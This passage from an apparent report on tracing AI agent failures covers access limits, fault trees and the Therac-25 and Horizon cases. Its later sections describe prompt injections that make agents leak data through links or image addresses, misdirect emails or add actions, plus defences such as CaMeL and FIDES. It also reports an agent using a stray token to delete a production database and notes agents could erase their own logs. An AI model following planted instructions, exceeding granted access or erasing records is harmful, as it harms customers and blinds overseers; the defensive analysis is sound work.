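The list can still settle some cases. An investigator can draw each permission as an arrow and assume that every program along the way will pass on anything it is asked to. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent to the damaged file, the agent did not change the file by any route the system's rules allow. If there is a chain, the agent may have changed it, and the investigator has to find out how the programs in between behave. Miller leaves out covert channels, through which programs communicate by side effects such as timing, so the agent might still have influenced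 the file without a chain. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) later defined these informal notions formally.

An agent with no network access can also leak data through a service that has it. Suppose the shop's firewall blocks the support agent from the internet, but the agent can ask an internal service to fetch a courier's tracking page. If the service accepts any web address, the agent can leak a customer's details by putting them in the address of a page on an outsider's site. The firewall's log would show only a permitted connection from the fetching service. An investigator who reads "no network access" in the agent's configuration could then wrongly rule out the agent. Drawing the arrows from the agent to the services it can call would show that the fetching service's log also needs checking. The security company Semgrep, in *Security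 Like It's 1977* (2026), expects AI agents on the web to create many more confused deputies.

Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. But some programs needed more than two, and the rules for opening files kept growing. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors", which makes it hard to keep a check small enough to verify.

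Hardy's preferred solution was object capabilities. In this literature, a capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a reference to its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a reference to the billing file could not give the compiler one. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as Hardy's article, shows how to do this on a modern system. The program that launches the compiler uses its own limited rights to open the output file, then passes the compiler only the open file.

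Object capabilities narrow an investigation because whatever caused the damage must have held a reference to the thing it damaged, and somebody must have supplied that reference. They don't prevent every mistake, since a compiler with two references could still write to the wrong one. They are fundamentally different from lists of permissions, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. The paper also gives the first formal definition, for programming languages, of freedom from confused-deputy attacks.

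### Languages that narrow the search

Programming languages provide some evidence on how well it works to confine a type of fault to one part of a system. In C and C++, almost any line can write past the end of a block of memory or use memory that the program has already released. The damage often appears later and elsewhere, so the line that crashes may be unrelated to the cause. Rust's compiler rejects code that could make these errors unless the programmer puts it in a block marked "unsafe". When memory is corrupted in a Rust program, engineers can start by checking those blocks.

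*Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (2020) checked this against the Rust flaws in the CVE catalogue. Every memory-safety bug in its collection involved unsafe code, except one where the compiler accepted a program it should have rejected. The unsafe code was sometimes in a library, so a program with no unsafe code of its own can still have such a bug. An investigator therefore has to search the libraries and the compiler too, much as the shop's investigator has to check whatever enforces the limits.

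*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, of which about 4% are in unsafe blocks. Those roughly 200,000 lines are the first to suspect when looking for a memory-safety flaw. At the time, Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in all of Android's Rust and fixed it before release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

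The contrast is huge, but the exact ratio is unreliable because it rests on a single Rust flaw and people have had longer to find bugs in the older code. In an earlier post, *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), Google reported that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 as developers wrote more new code in safer languages, but warned that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation.

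Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes and need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. This fits the idea that reviewers have less to worry about, but Rust differs from C++ in many other ways. The figures also don't measure how quickly engineers find the cause of a failure.

The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel shows how the "unsafe" marking helps an investigator. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) explains that the fault surfaced at an unsafe operation that removed an item from a list. According to a comment beside the operation, it was safe because the item would be either in its owner's list or in no list. But another function moved the items to a temporary list and then released the lock that kept other parts of the program from accessing them. Two parts of the program could then change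 the same item at once, which corrupted memory and crashed the system.

The engineers fixed the other function and left the unsafe line alone, so someone who read only the unsafe block would have found nothing wrong with it. The comment made the search manageable because it stated an assumption, and the engineers then only had to find the code that broke it. Engineers could document hard limits the same way, by writing next to a firewall rule what else must be true for it to work.

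(The other 159 kernel CVEs that Kroah-Hartman counted that day were for C code. The kernel contains far more C than Rust, so the comparison says little about which is safer.)

Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, tried to narrow the search for a wider range of problems. Joe-E is a subset of Java designed to let a reviewer confirm a security property by reading only a small part of a program. Their simplest example is a log that lets other code add entries but never change or remove them. In Joe-E, a reviewer can confirm this by reading the dozen or so lines that define the log.

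The same lines guarantee nothing in ordinary Java, because code elsewhere in the program can use a feature called reflection to reach the log's private contents. Java programs can also call outside code that ignores the language's rules. The reviewer would have to read the entire program to be sure the log is intact. Joe-E bans these features and requires that data accessible from everywhere in the program can't change. Code can then affect only the things it has received a reference to, which makes Joe-E an object-capability language.

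Java's standard library was a harder problem, because many of its functions give a program more access than it was granted. For example, one function returns the folder that contains a given file, so a program with a reference to a single file could work its way up to the root folder and open every file on the disk. Mettler and colleagues reviewed the library and allowed only the functions they judged safe. They consider this reliance on judgment a substantial weakness of their approach, since one wrong decision would undermine the guarantees. Reviewers of an earlier object-capability language, E, had found that its designers mistakenly allowed several unsafe functions.

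Mettler and colleagues tested Joe-E on Waterken, a server that runs web applications that don't trust each other. Waterken consists of about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java, so Joe-E's stricter rules cover about three-quarters of the code. The Java still needs the same careful review as before. Mettler and colleagues say these rules helped them review Waterken's security, but they designed Joe-E themselves and give no reviewing times. Mettler's later dissertation, *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, calls a system "reviewably secure" if an experienced programmer with the source code can easily verify its security. That is a good goal for a hard limit too, because an investigator may have to verify the limit in a hurry.

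### Showing that a limit held

A well-designed limit may still have been off on the night of the incident. The shop's investigator can look for three kinds of evidence that the firewall rule was working when the address changed.

The first is a saved copy of the configuration, with a record of when anybody changed it, because today's settings may differ from those in place at the time of the failure. Even the right copy shows only what the firewall was supposed to do. An engineer can save a new rule and forget to load it, so it helps if the firewall also regularly records which rules it is running.

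Records from the enforcement point are more direct evidence that a limit was working. If the firewall's log shows that it refused outside logins at 2:10 and 2:50, it was probably also refusing them when the address changed at 2:30. But if the log contains no refusals that night, the investigator can't tell whether nobody tried or the rule was off. The log also needs to be stored where neither the agent nor anyone with a stolen key can edit it.

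These records should show which limit was triggered. In the Android near miss, the flawed code tried to write past the end of its block of memory and hit a guard page, an area placed there to catch such writes, so the program crashed visibly instead of silently corrupting memory. But Vander Stoep recounts that the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed down the engineers handling it. Google has since changed the reports.

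Routine tests can provide evidence that a limit was working on nights with little other activity. Suppose a small program tries to log in from an outside address every hour and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Suppose the rule blocking such logins is off 1% of the time, and 90% of that time comes from outages longer than an hour, such as when an engineer forgets to switch it back on. If the tests before and after the address change were both refused, no long outage was under way, so the probability that the rule was off falls from 1% to about 0.1% at most.

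The test has to show that the firewall rule is what blocks the connection. If the program uses an invalid key, the database will refuse it even when the rule is off, and the test will still pass. The program needs a working key, preferably one with no access to real orders, and it has to connect from outside the shop's network.

Even a good test covers only the route it uses. Hourly refusals at the firewall are strong evidence that the rule was on, but they would look the same if the database had a backup connection that bypassed the firewall. To rule that out, somebody has to trace the routes into the database, which is much easier before an incident than after one.

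## How accident investigators rule out causes, and how they have gone wrong

Engineers built restrictions into aircraft, reactors and medical machines long before anyone deployed an AI agent, and investigators used those restrictions to narrow the search for the cause of a failure. Their methods are more mature than any available for diagnosing agent failures. But investigators have also made some disastrous mistakes with them, often because someone declared a cause impossible and everyone stopped looking for it.

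### Fault trees

So far the shop's investigator has had a list of five explanations. A fault tree adds what would have to happen for each one to be true. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. An engineer writes the failure, called the top event, at the top of the page and works down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins events when all of them have to happen. The branches end in basic events, which the engineer doesn't break down further.

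A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if it would no longer be enough without any one of its events. At the shop, the top event is a wrong address change, and there are five minimal cut sets:

| Cut set | Events that must coincide | If the support agent becomes read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The support agent can change addresses (W), and the model misreads a request (M) | Disappears |
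| Prompt injection | W, and the model follows planted instructions (P) | Disappears |
| Stale memory | W, and the model acts on an outdated note (N) | Disappears |
| Shared credential | The returns agent can use the support agent's key (S), and it enters a wrong address (R) | Remains |
| Stolen key | An outsider has the key (K), and the database accepts it from outside the shop's server (L) | Remains |

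With a plus sign for OR and multiplication for AND, the whole tree is

T = W·(M + P + N) + S·R + K·L

Multiplying out the bracket gives the five cut sets. W, M and K together would also produce a wrong change, but that combination isn't minimal because W and M are enough without K.

Suppose the shop takes the address-change tool away from the support agent. The agent now drafts each change, and a member of staff approves and enters it. W is no longer true, so the three cut sets that contain it disappear. The other two remain because the key itself still allows changes, which the returns agent needs for its work.

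The new arrangement also adds a cut set in which the agent drafts a wrong change and the member of staff carelessly approves it. A misreading, an injection or a stale note could each cause the wrong draft, so the old causes can still do harm, but only if staff approve the change. If the agent drafts 1,000 changes a month, 5 of them are wrong and staff overlook one wrong draft in ten, a wrong address gets through about once every two months. This assumes that staff are equally likely to overlook any wrong draft, but a planted message that gives a convincing reason for the change might fool both the model and the staff.

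Besides shortening the list of causes, this limit helps the investigator tell the remaining ones apart. Before, all five causes would have left much the same row in the database, under the same key. Now an approved change appears under the name of the person who entered it, so a change under the shared key points to the returns agent or a thief.

People have begun to draw fault trees for AI failures. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius, who used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. Published reports are often wrong or incomplete, so a tree drawn from them is probably best treated as a list of possible causes to check.

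### Partitions and flight recorders

Aircraft designers limit how far a fault can spread. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains that each function, such as the autopilot or the automatic throttle, traditionally had its own computer. The computers generally exchanged only sensor and control data, so a fault in one had few ways to affect another.

Newer designs put several functions on a shared computer, where a faulty program could overwrite another program's memory or use up its processor time. Partitioning restores the separation by having the operating system give each function its own area of memory and slots of processor time. The industry standard ARINC 653 describes how such a system should behave. If the partitions work, a crash in a maintenance program can't explain a frozen autopilot on the same computer. The investigator can then concentrate on the autopilot,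 the shared computer and whatever data reached the autopilot through its permitted connections.

As with the shop's firewall, someone has to show that the partitions hold. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, quotes a warning that complying with the ARINC 653 standard doesn't assure robust partitioning. The standard defines what the partitions should do, but the manufacturer still has to produce evidence that they do it.

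Even perfect partitions only rule out candidate causes. To find which remaining candidate caused an accident, investigators need positive evidence, meaning a trace that the cause itself left behind. Flight recorders are built to capture such traces. One stores measurements such as speed, heading and control positions, another stores cockpit sound, and both sit in cases that can survive a crash.

Missing measurements show how much investigators rely on flight recorders. In September 1994, USAir Flight 427 rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. The aircraft's movements suggested that the rudder had swung hard to one side. But the recorder had not stored the positions of the rudder or the pilots' pedals, so investigators couldn't look up whether a pilot had pushed the wrong pedal or the rudder had moved by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board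 took more than four years to conclude that a valve had most likely jammed and sent the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command. American regulators have since required recorders to store many more measurements.

In an agent failure, a database row with a wrong address shows what happened, as the aircraft's flight path does. The investigator also needs a record of the inputs to know whether the model misread a request or followed somebody else's instructions.

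### An overdose the maker thought impossible

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the case from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that kept the beam off if the machine was set up wrongly. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

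AECL had drawn up a fault tree for the machine in 1983. The company assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification. That figure apparently covered only hardware failures. So when patients began to report burns, AECL's safety analysis omitted the programming errors that had caused them.

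After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a faulty switch, modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. In its report to the US regulator, it conceded that it couldn't be sure of the cause.

That claim misled a hospital in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed striped reddening on her hip in December 1985. The staff went through the possible causes carefully:

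- Chemotherapy should have affected other treated areas too, and would not have produced stripes.
- The patient slept on a heating pad, so the staff x-rayed it, but its wires didn't match the pattern.
- Slots in the machine's trays could have produced stripes, but the staff had already discarded the trays and couldn't reproduce the arrangement.
- AECL replied to their letter with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have delivered an overdose.

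The staff settled on "cause unknown". Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed the accelerator could malfunction, given such a large improvement in safety. They had tested the heating pad themselves but relied solely on the manufacturer's assurances about the accelerator.

In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt what seemed like an electric shock during treatment. The machine's display showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the actual dose was too high for its sensors to measure. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, which an independent firm ruled out. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it overdosed a second patient.

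Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator to retrace what she had done. Both times she had typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. After much practice, Hager could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager explained that they had to type quickly. Their earlier failure to reproduce it was weak evidence against a fault, because none of their tests had included a fast enough correction.

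The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use one kept blowing its fuses, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to certain ways of editing the settings. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. The fuses had been blowing for years, an early warning that nobody had investigated. Operators of an AI agent could get the same kind of warning by reading a log of its blocked actions.

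### Branch accounts that only one person could have changed

The Therac-25's maker was wrong about what its machine could do, and a similar error about a computer system helped send innocent people to prison in the Post Office Horizon cases. The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu came to run, in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reported that between 1999 and 2015 courts wrongfully convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of stealing.

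The case against a subpostmaster depended heavily on elimination. It wrongly assumed that the Horizon software was accurate and that nobody outside the branch could alter its accounts, so a shortfall had to come from somebody in the branch. Fraser (2019), the judge in a civil case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office, found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls throughout the period from 2000 to 2017. Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

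Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave written evidence in the same proceedings that he had changed branch accounts remotely, and Fujitsu's witnesses replied that this was impossible. The Post Office's expert sided with Fujitsu and said he had "established" that subpostmasters would have seen any such change. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses admitted that Roll was right, and one confirmed that the entries would look as if the subpostmaster had made them. The expert still wouldn't withdraw his opinion, which Fraser called an egregious failure of impartiality.

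Horizon had permission controls, including a role that let its holder do almost anything to the data. Fujitsu's own documents stated that the support team should not have this role, but the whole team had it for many years. An investigator who read only the documents would have concluded that the team's access was limited. An audit in 2011 identified weaknesses in the permission controls, and Fujitsu did not promptly correct them.

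The logs also cannot show how many shortfalls, if any, came from remote changes. Fujitsu kept no logs of privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, it recorded when they logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The surviving records show 2,175 uses of the powerful role between 2009 and 2019, roughly one every working day. Software bugs may well have caused more shortfalls than remote changes did, and Fraser did not decide the cause of any individual loss. But the prosecutions depended on the possibility of outside interference being negligible, which no record could show.

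Subpostmasters were in a poor position to find the real cause, because the organisations that insisted the system was working also controlled the evidence they needed. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Only audit data held by Fujitsu showed which keys somebody had pressed in a branch, and Fujitsu charged the Post Office to retrieve it.

The public inquiry has so far published one volume of its final report, in July 2025. In it, the inquiry concluded that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised that Horizon had faults, but kept up "the fiction" that its figures were always right while they prosecuted subpostmasters (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The other five volumes cover the history from Horizon's origins to 2026. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair wrote that they were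 still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*), so the inquiry has not yet published its findings on who knew what.

The shop could repeat the Post Office's mistake on a small scale. If its engineers say that only the support agent can change an address at night, the investigator should ask who holds an administrator account and whether a change made from that account would look different in the database from one made by the agent.

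### Negative corpus

Fire investigators use the term "negative corpus" for reaching a conclusion by elimination alone. A fire often destroys the evidence of how it started. An investigator may rule out the wiring, the heater and the cigarettes, find no sign of anything else, and conclude that somebody lit the fire with a flame and took the lighter away. Prosecutors have used this reasoning to argue that a fire was arson.

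The 2011 edition of NFPA 921, the main American guide to fire investigation, explicitly rejected the method. Cozen O'Connor's *Establishing the Cause of a Fire Through the Process of Elimination* (2013) quotes the passage, which objects to treating elimination as proof of an ignition source "for which there is no evidence of its existence". The guide's reason is that such a hypothesis can't be tested. If the theory is that the lighter is gone, finding no lighter fits it, and so does almost anything else the investigator finds.

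A year after the rule, Smith (2012) wrote in *The Death of Negative Corpus* that parts of the profession still relied on the practice. It was still in dispute in 2025, when a defendant in a New Jersey case asked the judge to exclude a detective's opinion that somebody had deliberately lit a fire at a front door. The defendant accused the detective of using negative corpus to reach that conclusion.

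Elimination is still legitimate. The podcast Fire Investigation INFOCUS recounts a fire in a commercial building where the investigator found no obvious ignition source, and the defence tried to dismiss his conclusion as negative corpus. But there had been several small fires at knee height, which are hard to explain as accidental. He had also documented how he eliminated each alternative and used test burns to build a timeline, and the jury convicted.

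Eliminating some causes does make the others more likely, so rejecting negative corpus goes slightly too far as a claim about probability. But a guide for expert witnesses has good reason to be strict, because the remaining cause is often a crime and the investigator may have eliminated the others carelessly.

The most likely negative-corpus verdict for an AI agent is "the model made a mistake". This verdict is always available because any model sometimes makes mistakes, and a mistake could explain almost any outcome. The shop's investigator may find no injection, no stale note and no sign of a stolen key, and still have no evidence of a misreading. Positive evidence would be a message from another customer that contains the new address, followed by a tool call that applies it to the wrong order. Without something like that, the investigator can conclude only that a misreading is the most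 likely of the causes considered.

### The objection to looking for one cause

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-author Turner wrote in their Therac-25 study that attributing an accident to a single cause is "usually a serious mistake". Most earlier accounts of the accidents had blamed a software error and stopped there. AECL fixed the error behind the Tyler overdoses, but in January 1987 a different one caused a second overdose in Yakima. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there will always be another bug". The deeper problems were a design that relied on software for safety, poor engineering practice and a company with no reliable way of following up reports of injuries.

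*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, calls the temptation to look for a root cause "root cause seduction". Finding one gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's error or a broken part, fix it, and later have the same accident again. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) also notes that international regulators want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes.

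Leveson's alternative is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. It treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, and looks for the reasons why the existing controls were inadequate. At the shop, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The investigator defines the hazard, which is that an order can go to an address its owner didn't choose, and writes down the events without assigning blame.
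2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom. The database's rules restrict the agents, engineers set the rules, and managers set the engineers' priorities. The diagram also shows what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each controller, they work out why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Perhaps an engineer gave the returns agent the existing key because a new one needed a manager's approval and the launch was the next day.
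4. They look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication. Perhaps nobody told the person responsible for security that a second agent existed.
5. They recommend changes and arrange for somebody to check that the changes work.

Using limits to rule out causes could make root cause seduction worse. An investigator who quickly narrows five explanations to one may feel that the work is finished. If the remaining explanation is a misreading, the shop might add a sentence to the agent's instructions and never ask why an agent could change addresses without confirmation.

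Investigators can also make a logical mistake that fault trees help expose. Elimination works only on competing explanations. The events in a cut set cause the failure together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. In the Instagram break-ins, the chatbot passed on the hackers' requests and a separate piece of code failed to check the email address. An investigator who found the missing check and therefore ruled out the chatbot would have misunderstood the incident. Investigators should use limits to rule out whole cut sets. If the database rejects the stolen key from outside, they can rule out the theft without deciding who else was at fault.

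Even so, Leveson's objection is mostly about where an investigation stops, and limits don't force it to stop early. Investigators need to know which agent changed the address before they can usefully ask why the shop let it. Limits can also make the CAST diagram easier to draw, because each enforcement point is a control with an identifiable owner. If one was off, the investigator knows whom to ask. The objection is most serious for organisations that want only a quick answer, and they would probably investigate poorly without limits too.

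### What carries over to AI agents

Fault trees suit the parts of a deployment that behave like ordinary machinery, such as keys, firewall rules and database checks. Their probabilities are less reliable once a model is involved. Engineers can measure how often a worn valve fails, but an agent that is blocked may keep looking for another way to finish its task. Suppose five routes lead to the live database, and the limit on each fails independently 1% of the time. An agent that tries one route gets through 1% of the time, but an agent that tries all five gets through about 4.9%. The tree also needs a branch for routes that nobody intended, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file.

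Partitioning carries over well to memory, files and machines, but less well to messages. The autopilot's computer may receive a wrong altitude, but it will treat the number as an altitude. When one agent sends text to another, the text can contain instructions, so a fault or an attack can spread through a connection that is working as designed. The shop could reduce this risk by limiting its agents' messages to order numbers and a few fixed codes. An investigator could then rule out most ways for one agent to mislead the other, though an agent could still send a wrong order number.

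Flight recorders are the best model for an agent's records, but an agent with a shell may be able to delete or rewrite its own log, which a faulty rudder valve can't do to a flight recorder. The agent might do this without intending to hide anything, for example by deleting old logs when told to free up disk space. Aviation has faced a similar problem with people. When SilkAir Flight 185 crashed in Indonesia in 1997, both of its recorders had stopped before the final dive. American investigators thought a pilot had probably acted deliberately, while the Indonesian authorities could not determine the cause. For an agent, the equivalent of a crash-proof case is a log on a system where the agent can add entries but not change them. Horizon shows that the same restriction has to apply to the support staff.

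The rule against negative corpus applies to agents without much change, and so does most of CAST, because the people who configure and supervise agents work under the same pressures as people in other industries. The difficult step is explaining why an action seemed reasonable at the time. The Therac-25's operator remembered what she had typed, and Hager could check her account on the machine. A model's account of its own actions is much less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some final messages left out the harm. An investigator therefore has to rely more on records and on running the agent again.

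## Which limits rule out which causes in an AI agent

The shop's three limits ruled out the shared credential, the stale memory and the stolen key. Other limits rule out other causes, but each leaves some similar cause possible. The table covers eight limits a company can put on an agent. The second column assumes that the limit held.

| Limit | Cause it excludes | What stays possible | How to check that it held |
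|---|---|---|---|
| No outbound network | The agent sent data to an outside server or fetched instructions from one | A leak through the agent's replies, or through a service that has network access | Try to connect from the agent's machine, and read the firewall's log of refusals |
| Read-only access | The agent changed or deleted data with its own key | The agent found a broader key, or somebody acted on its wrong answer | Try to write with the agent's key, and search for other keys within its reach |
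| No memory between sessions | A note that the agent kept from an earlier session misled it | Outdated information in files, tickets or databases | Plant an unusual word in one session and look for it in the next session's input |
| No channel to other agents | Another agent passed on a mistake or a planted instruction | The same outside text reached both agents, or both made the same mistake | List everything that one agent can write and the other can read |
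| Separate credential for each run | Another agent or run made the change under this run's name | A thief used the key while it was valid | Compare the log of issued keys with the log of changes |
| Narrow typed tools instead of a shell | The agent improvised an action that no tool offers | A wrong value in a permitted field, or permitted actions that do harm together | Confirm which tools the agent had, and that none accepts free-form commands |
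| Untrusted text barred from choosing actions | A prompt injection added an action | False data in permitted fields, or a mistake by the model | Compare the agent's actions with the plan it made before reading the text |
| Fixed model and prompt versions | A recent update changed the agent's behaviour | Chance, new data, or a fault that was always there | Log the model version and exact prompt with every call |

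### What each limit leaves open

A firewall that blocks outbound connections doesn't stop a support agent from replying to customers, and a reply can carry data out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes how a malicious prompt could make a chatbot put a customer's data in a link or in the web address of an image. The data reaches the attacker when the customer clicks the link or their browser loads the image. That connection comes from the customer's device, so the agent's firewall doesn't log it.

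A read-only key doesn't rule out writes by the agent if the agent finds a key with broader permissions, as happened at PocketOS. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage there lasted 30 hours.

Deleting an agent's notes removes only one kind of memory. If the shop's support agent can comment on orders, it may read its own outdated comment months later. The returns agent could pass a mistake to the support agent through the same comments, even if the two never message each other. If both run on the same model, they may make the same mistake independently, which can look as if one copied the other.

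A typed tool accepts only certain kinds of value. The shop's address tool, for example, could take only an order number and an address. A shell accepts any command, and a tool that runs any database query is not much narrower. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote shell access whose changes left its user's computer unusable. An agent with only the address tool couldn't do that, but it could still enter the wrong order number. Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant restricted to finding and moving files could still put sensitive ones on a public network drive.

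A company that keeps its AI agent on one model version can rule out model updates as the cause of a failure. This cause is otherwise hard to identify afterwards. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined badly although each had looked beneficial alone. To rule out such updates, the company has to specify the exact version, because a general model name may later point to a newer model.

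Investigators can easily overestimate what a log proves about a limit. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that if a firewall allows a call that turns out to be destructive, its log shows that the call went through but not what it did to the database.

### Barring untrusted text from choosing actions

Keeping planted text from steering an agent is harder than blocking a network connection, because the agent usually has to read outside text to do its job. Suppose the shop's owner gives an email assistant this task: read today's emails about the lost parcels and, unless the parcels have turned up, send a summary to the courier's claims desk at the address in the emails. Something goes wrong, and the investigator suspects that one of the emails contained a prompt injection. It could have done harm in four ways:

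- **Extra action:** the assistant also forwarded a bank statement to an outsider.
- **Wrong recipient:** the summary went to the outsider instead of the claims desk.
- **False summary:** the summary reported two lost parcels instead of twenty.
- **Withheld claim:** the planted text said that the parcels had turned up, so the assistant sent nothing.

An ordinary agent puts the emails in the same input as the owner's request, so all four are possible.

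Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict what planted text can do. In one, called plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to a list of actions before it reads any email. Here the list would be to read today's emails and send one message. The planted text can't add a second message, but it can change the recipient and the summary. A fixed list also can't include the owner's "unless" condition, so the assistant would send the claim even if the parcels had turned up.

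Simon Willison proposed another design in 2023 that uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing the emails, while a quarantined model with no tools reads them and stores its results in named variables. Ordinary software fills in the variables' contents when a tool needs them, so the privileged model can have the summary sent to the address without seeing either. But the planted text can still make the quarantined model extract the wrong address.

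Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds checks on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. In the parcel task, it would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the owner's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that covers the whole task, including what to do if the parcels have turned up.
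2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the emails into a variable.
3. The program asks the quarantined model whether the parcels have turned up, what the claims desk's address is, and for a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each answer with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the email, a policy checks the recipient and the labels, and allows or denies the call.

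Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but lets the model plan one step at a time. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Anything derived from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If the owner, the claims desk and an outsider may read one email, but only the owner and the claims desk may read another, a summary of both may go only to the owner and the claims desk.

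FIDES hides untrusted text in variables. If the planning model opens one, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and a policy can block any consequential action. To find out whether the parcels have turned up, the model can instead ask a quarantined model for a yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer even when it comes from an untrusted email, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. But a false yes could still lead the agent to withhold the claim.

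| Design | Extra action | Wrong recipient | False summary | Withheld claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Plan-then-execute | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Excluded, because it always sends |
| Two models, or CaMeL without policies | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| CaMeL or FIDES with policies on actions and readers | Excluded | Excluded, unless the outsider may read all the emails | Possible | Possible |

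A stricter policy could require everything in the message to come from trusted text. That would also exclude the false summary, but the assistant would have to ask the owner before summarising emails from outsiders.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An ordinary agent had 152 successful injections against it, while FIDES had 21 when it only hid text and none when it also enforced its policies. But the zero excludes attacks that changed some text without redirecting the agent or leaking confidential data, so an investigator can't use it to rule out an attack that produced a false summary.

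CaMeL's program is useful evidence after an incident. Suppose the assistant forwarded the bank statement. If the saved program includes that step, the planted email didn't cause it, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything fetched the email. The investigator should look instead at the owner's request, a mistake by the model, or a tampered tool description. If the program doesn't include the step, either the interpreter failed or something else forwarded the statement.

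Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the program before it runs. Their tool turns the program into a diagram of its possible paths and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as never sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it returns that path as a counterexample. An investigator could run the same check on a saved program. However, the tool simplifies loops and can reject safe programs as a result, so a counterexample doesn't prove that the agent followed that path.

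None of these designs rules out an ordinary mistake by the model. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never opened the hidden variable that contained the transaction's description. It judged the transaction suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

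### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not exclude injections from the whole system. The researchers built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave the other two their tasks. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

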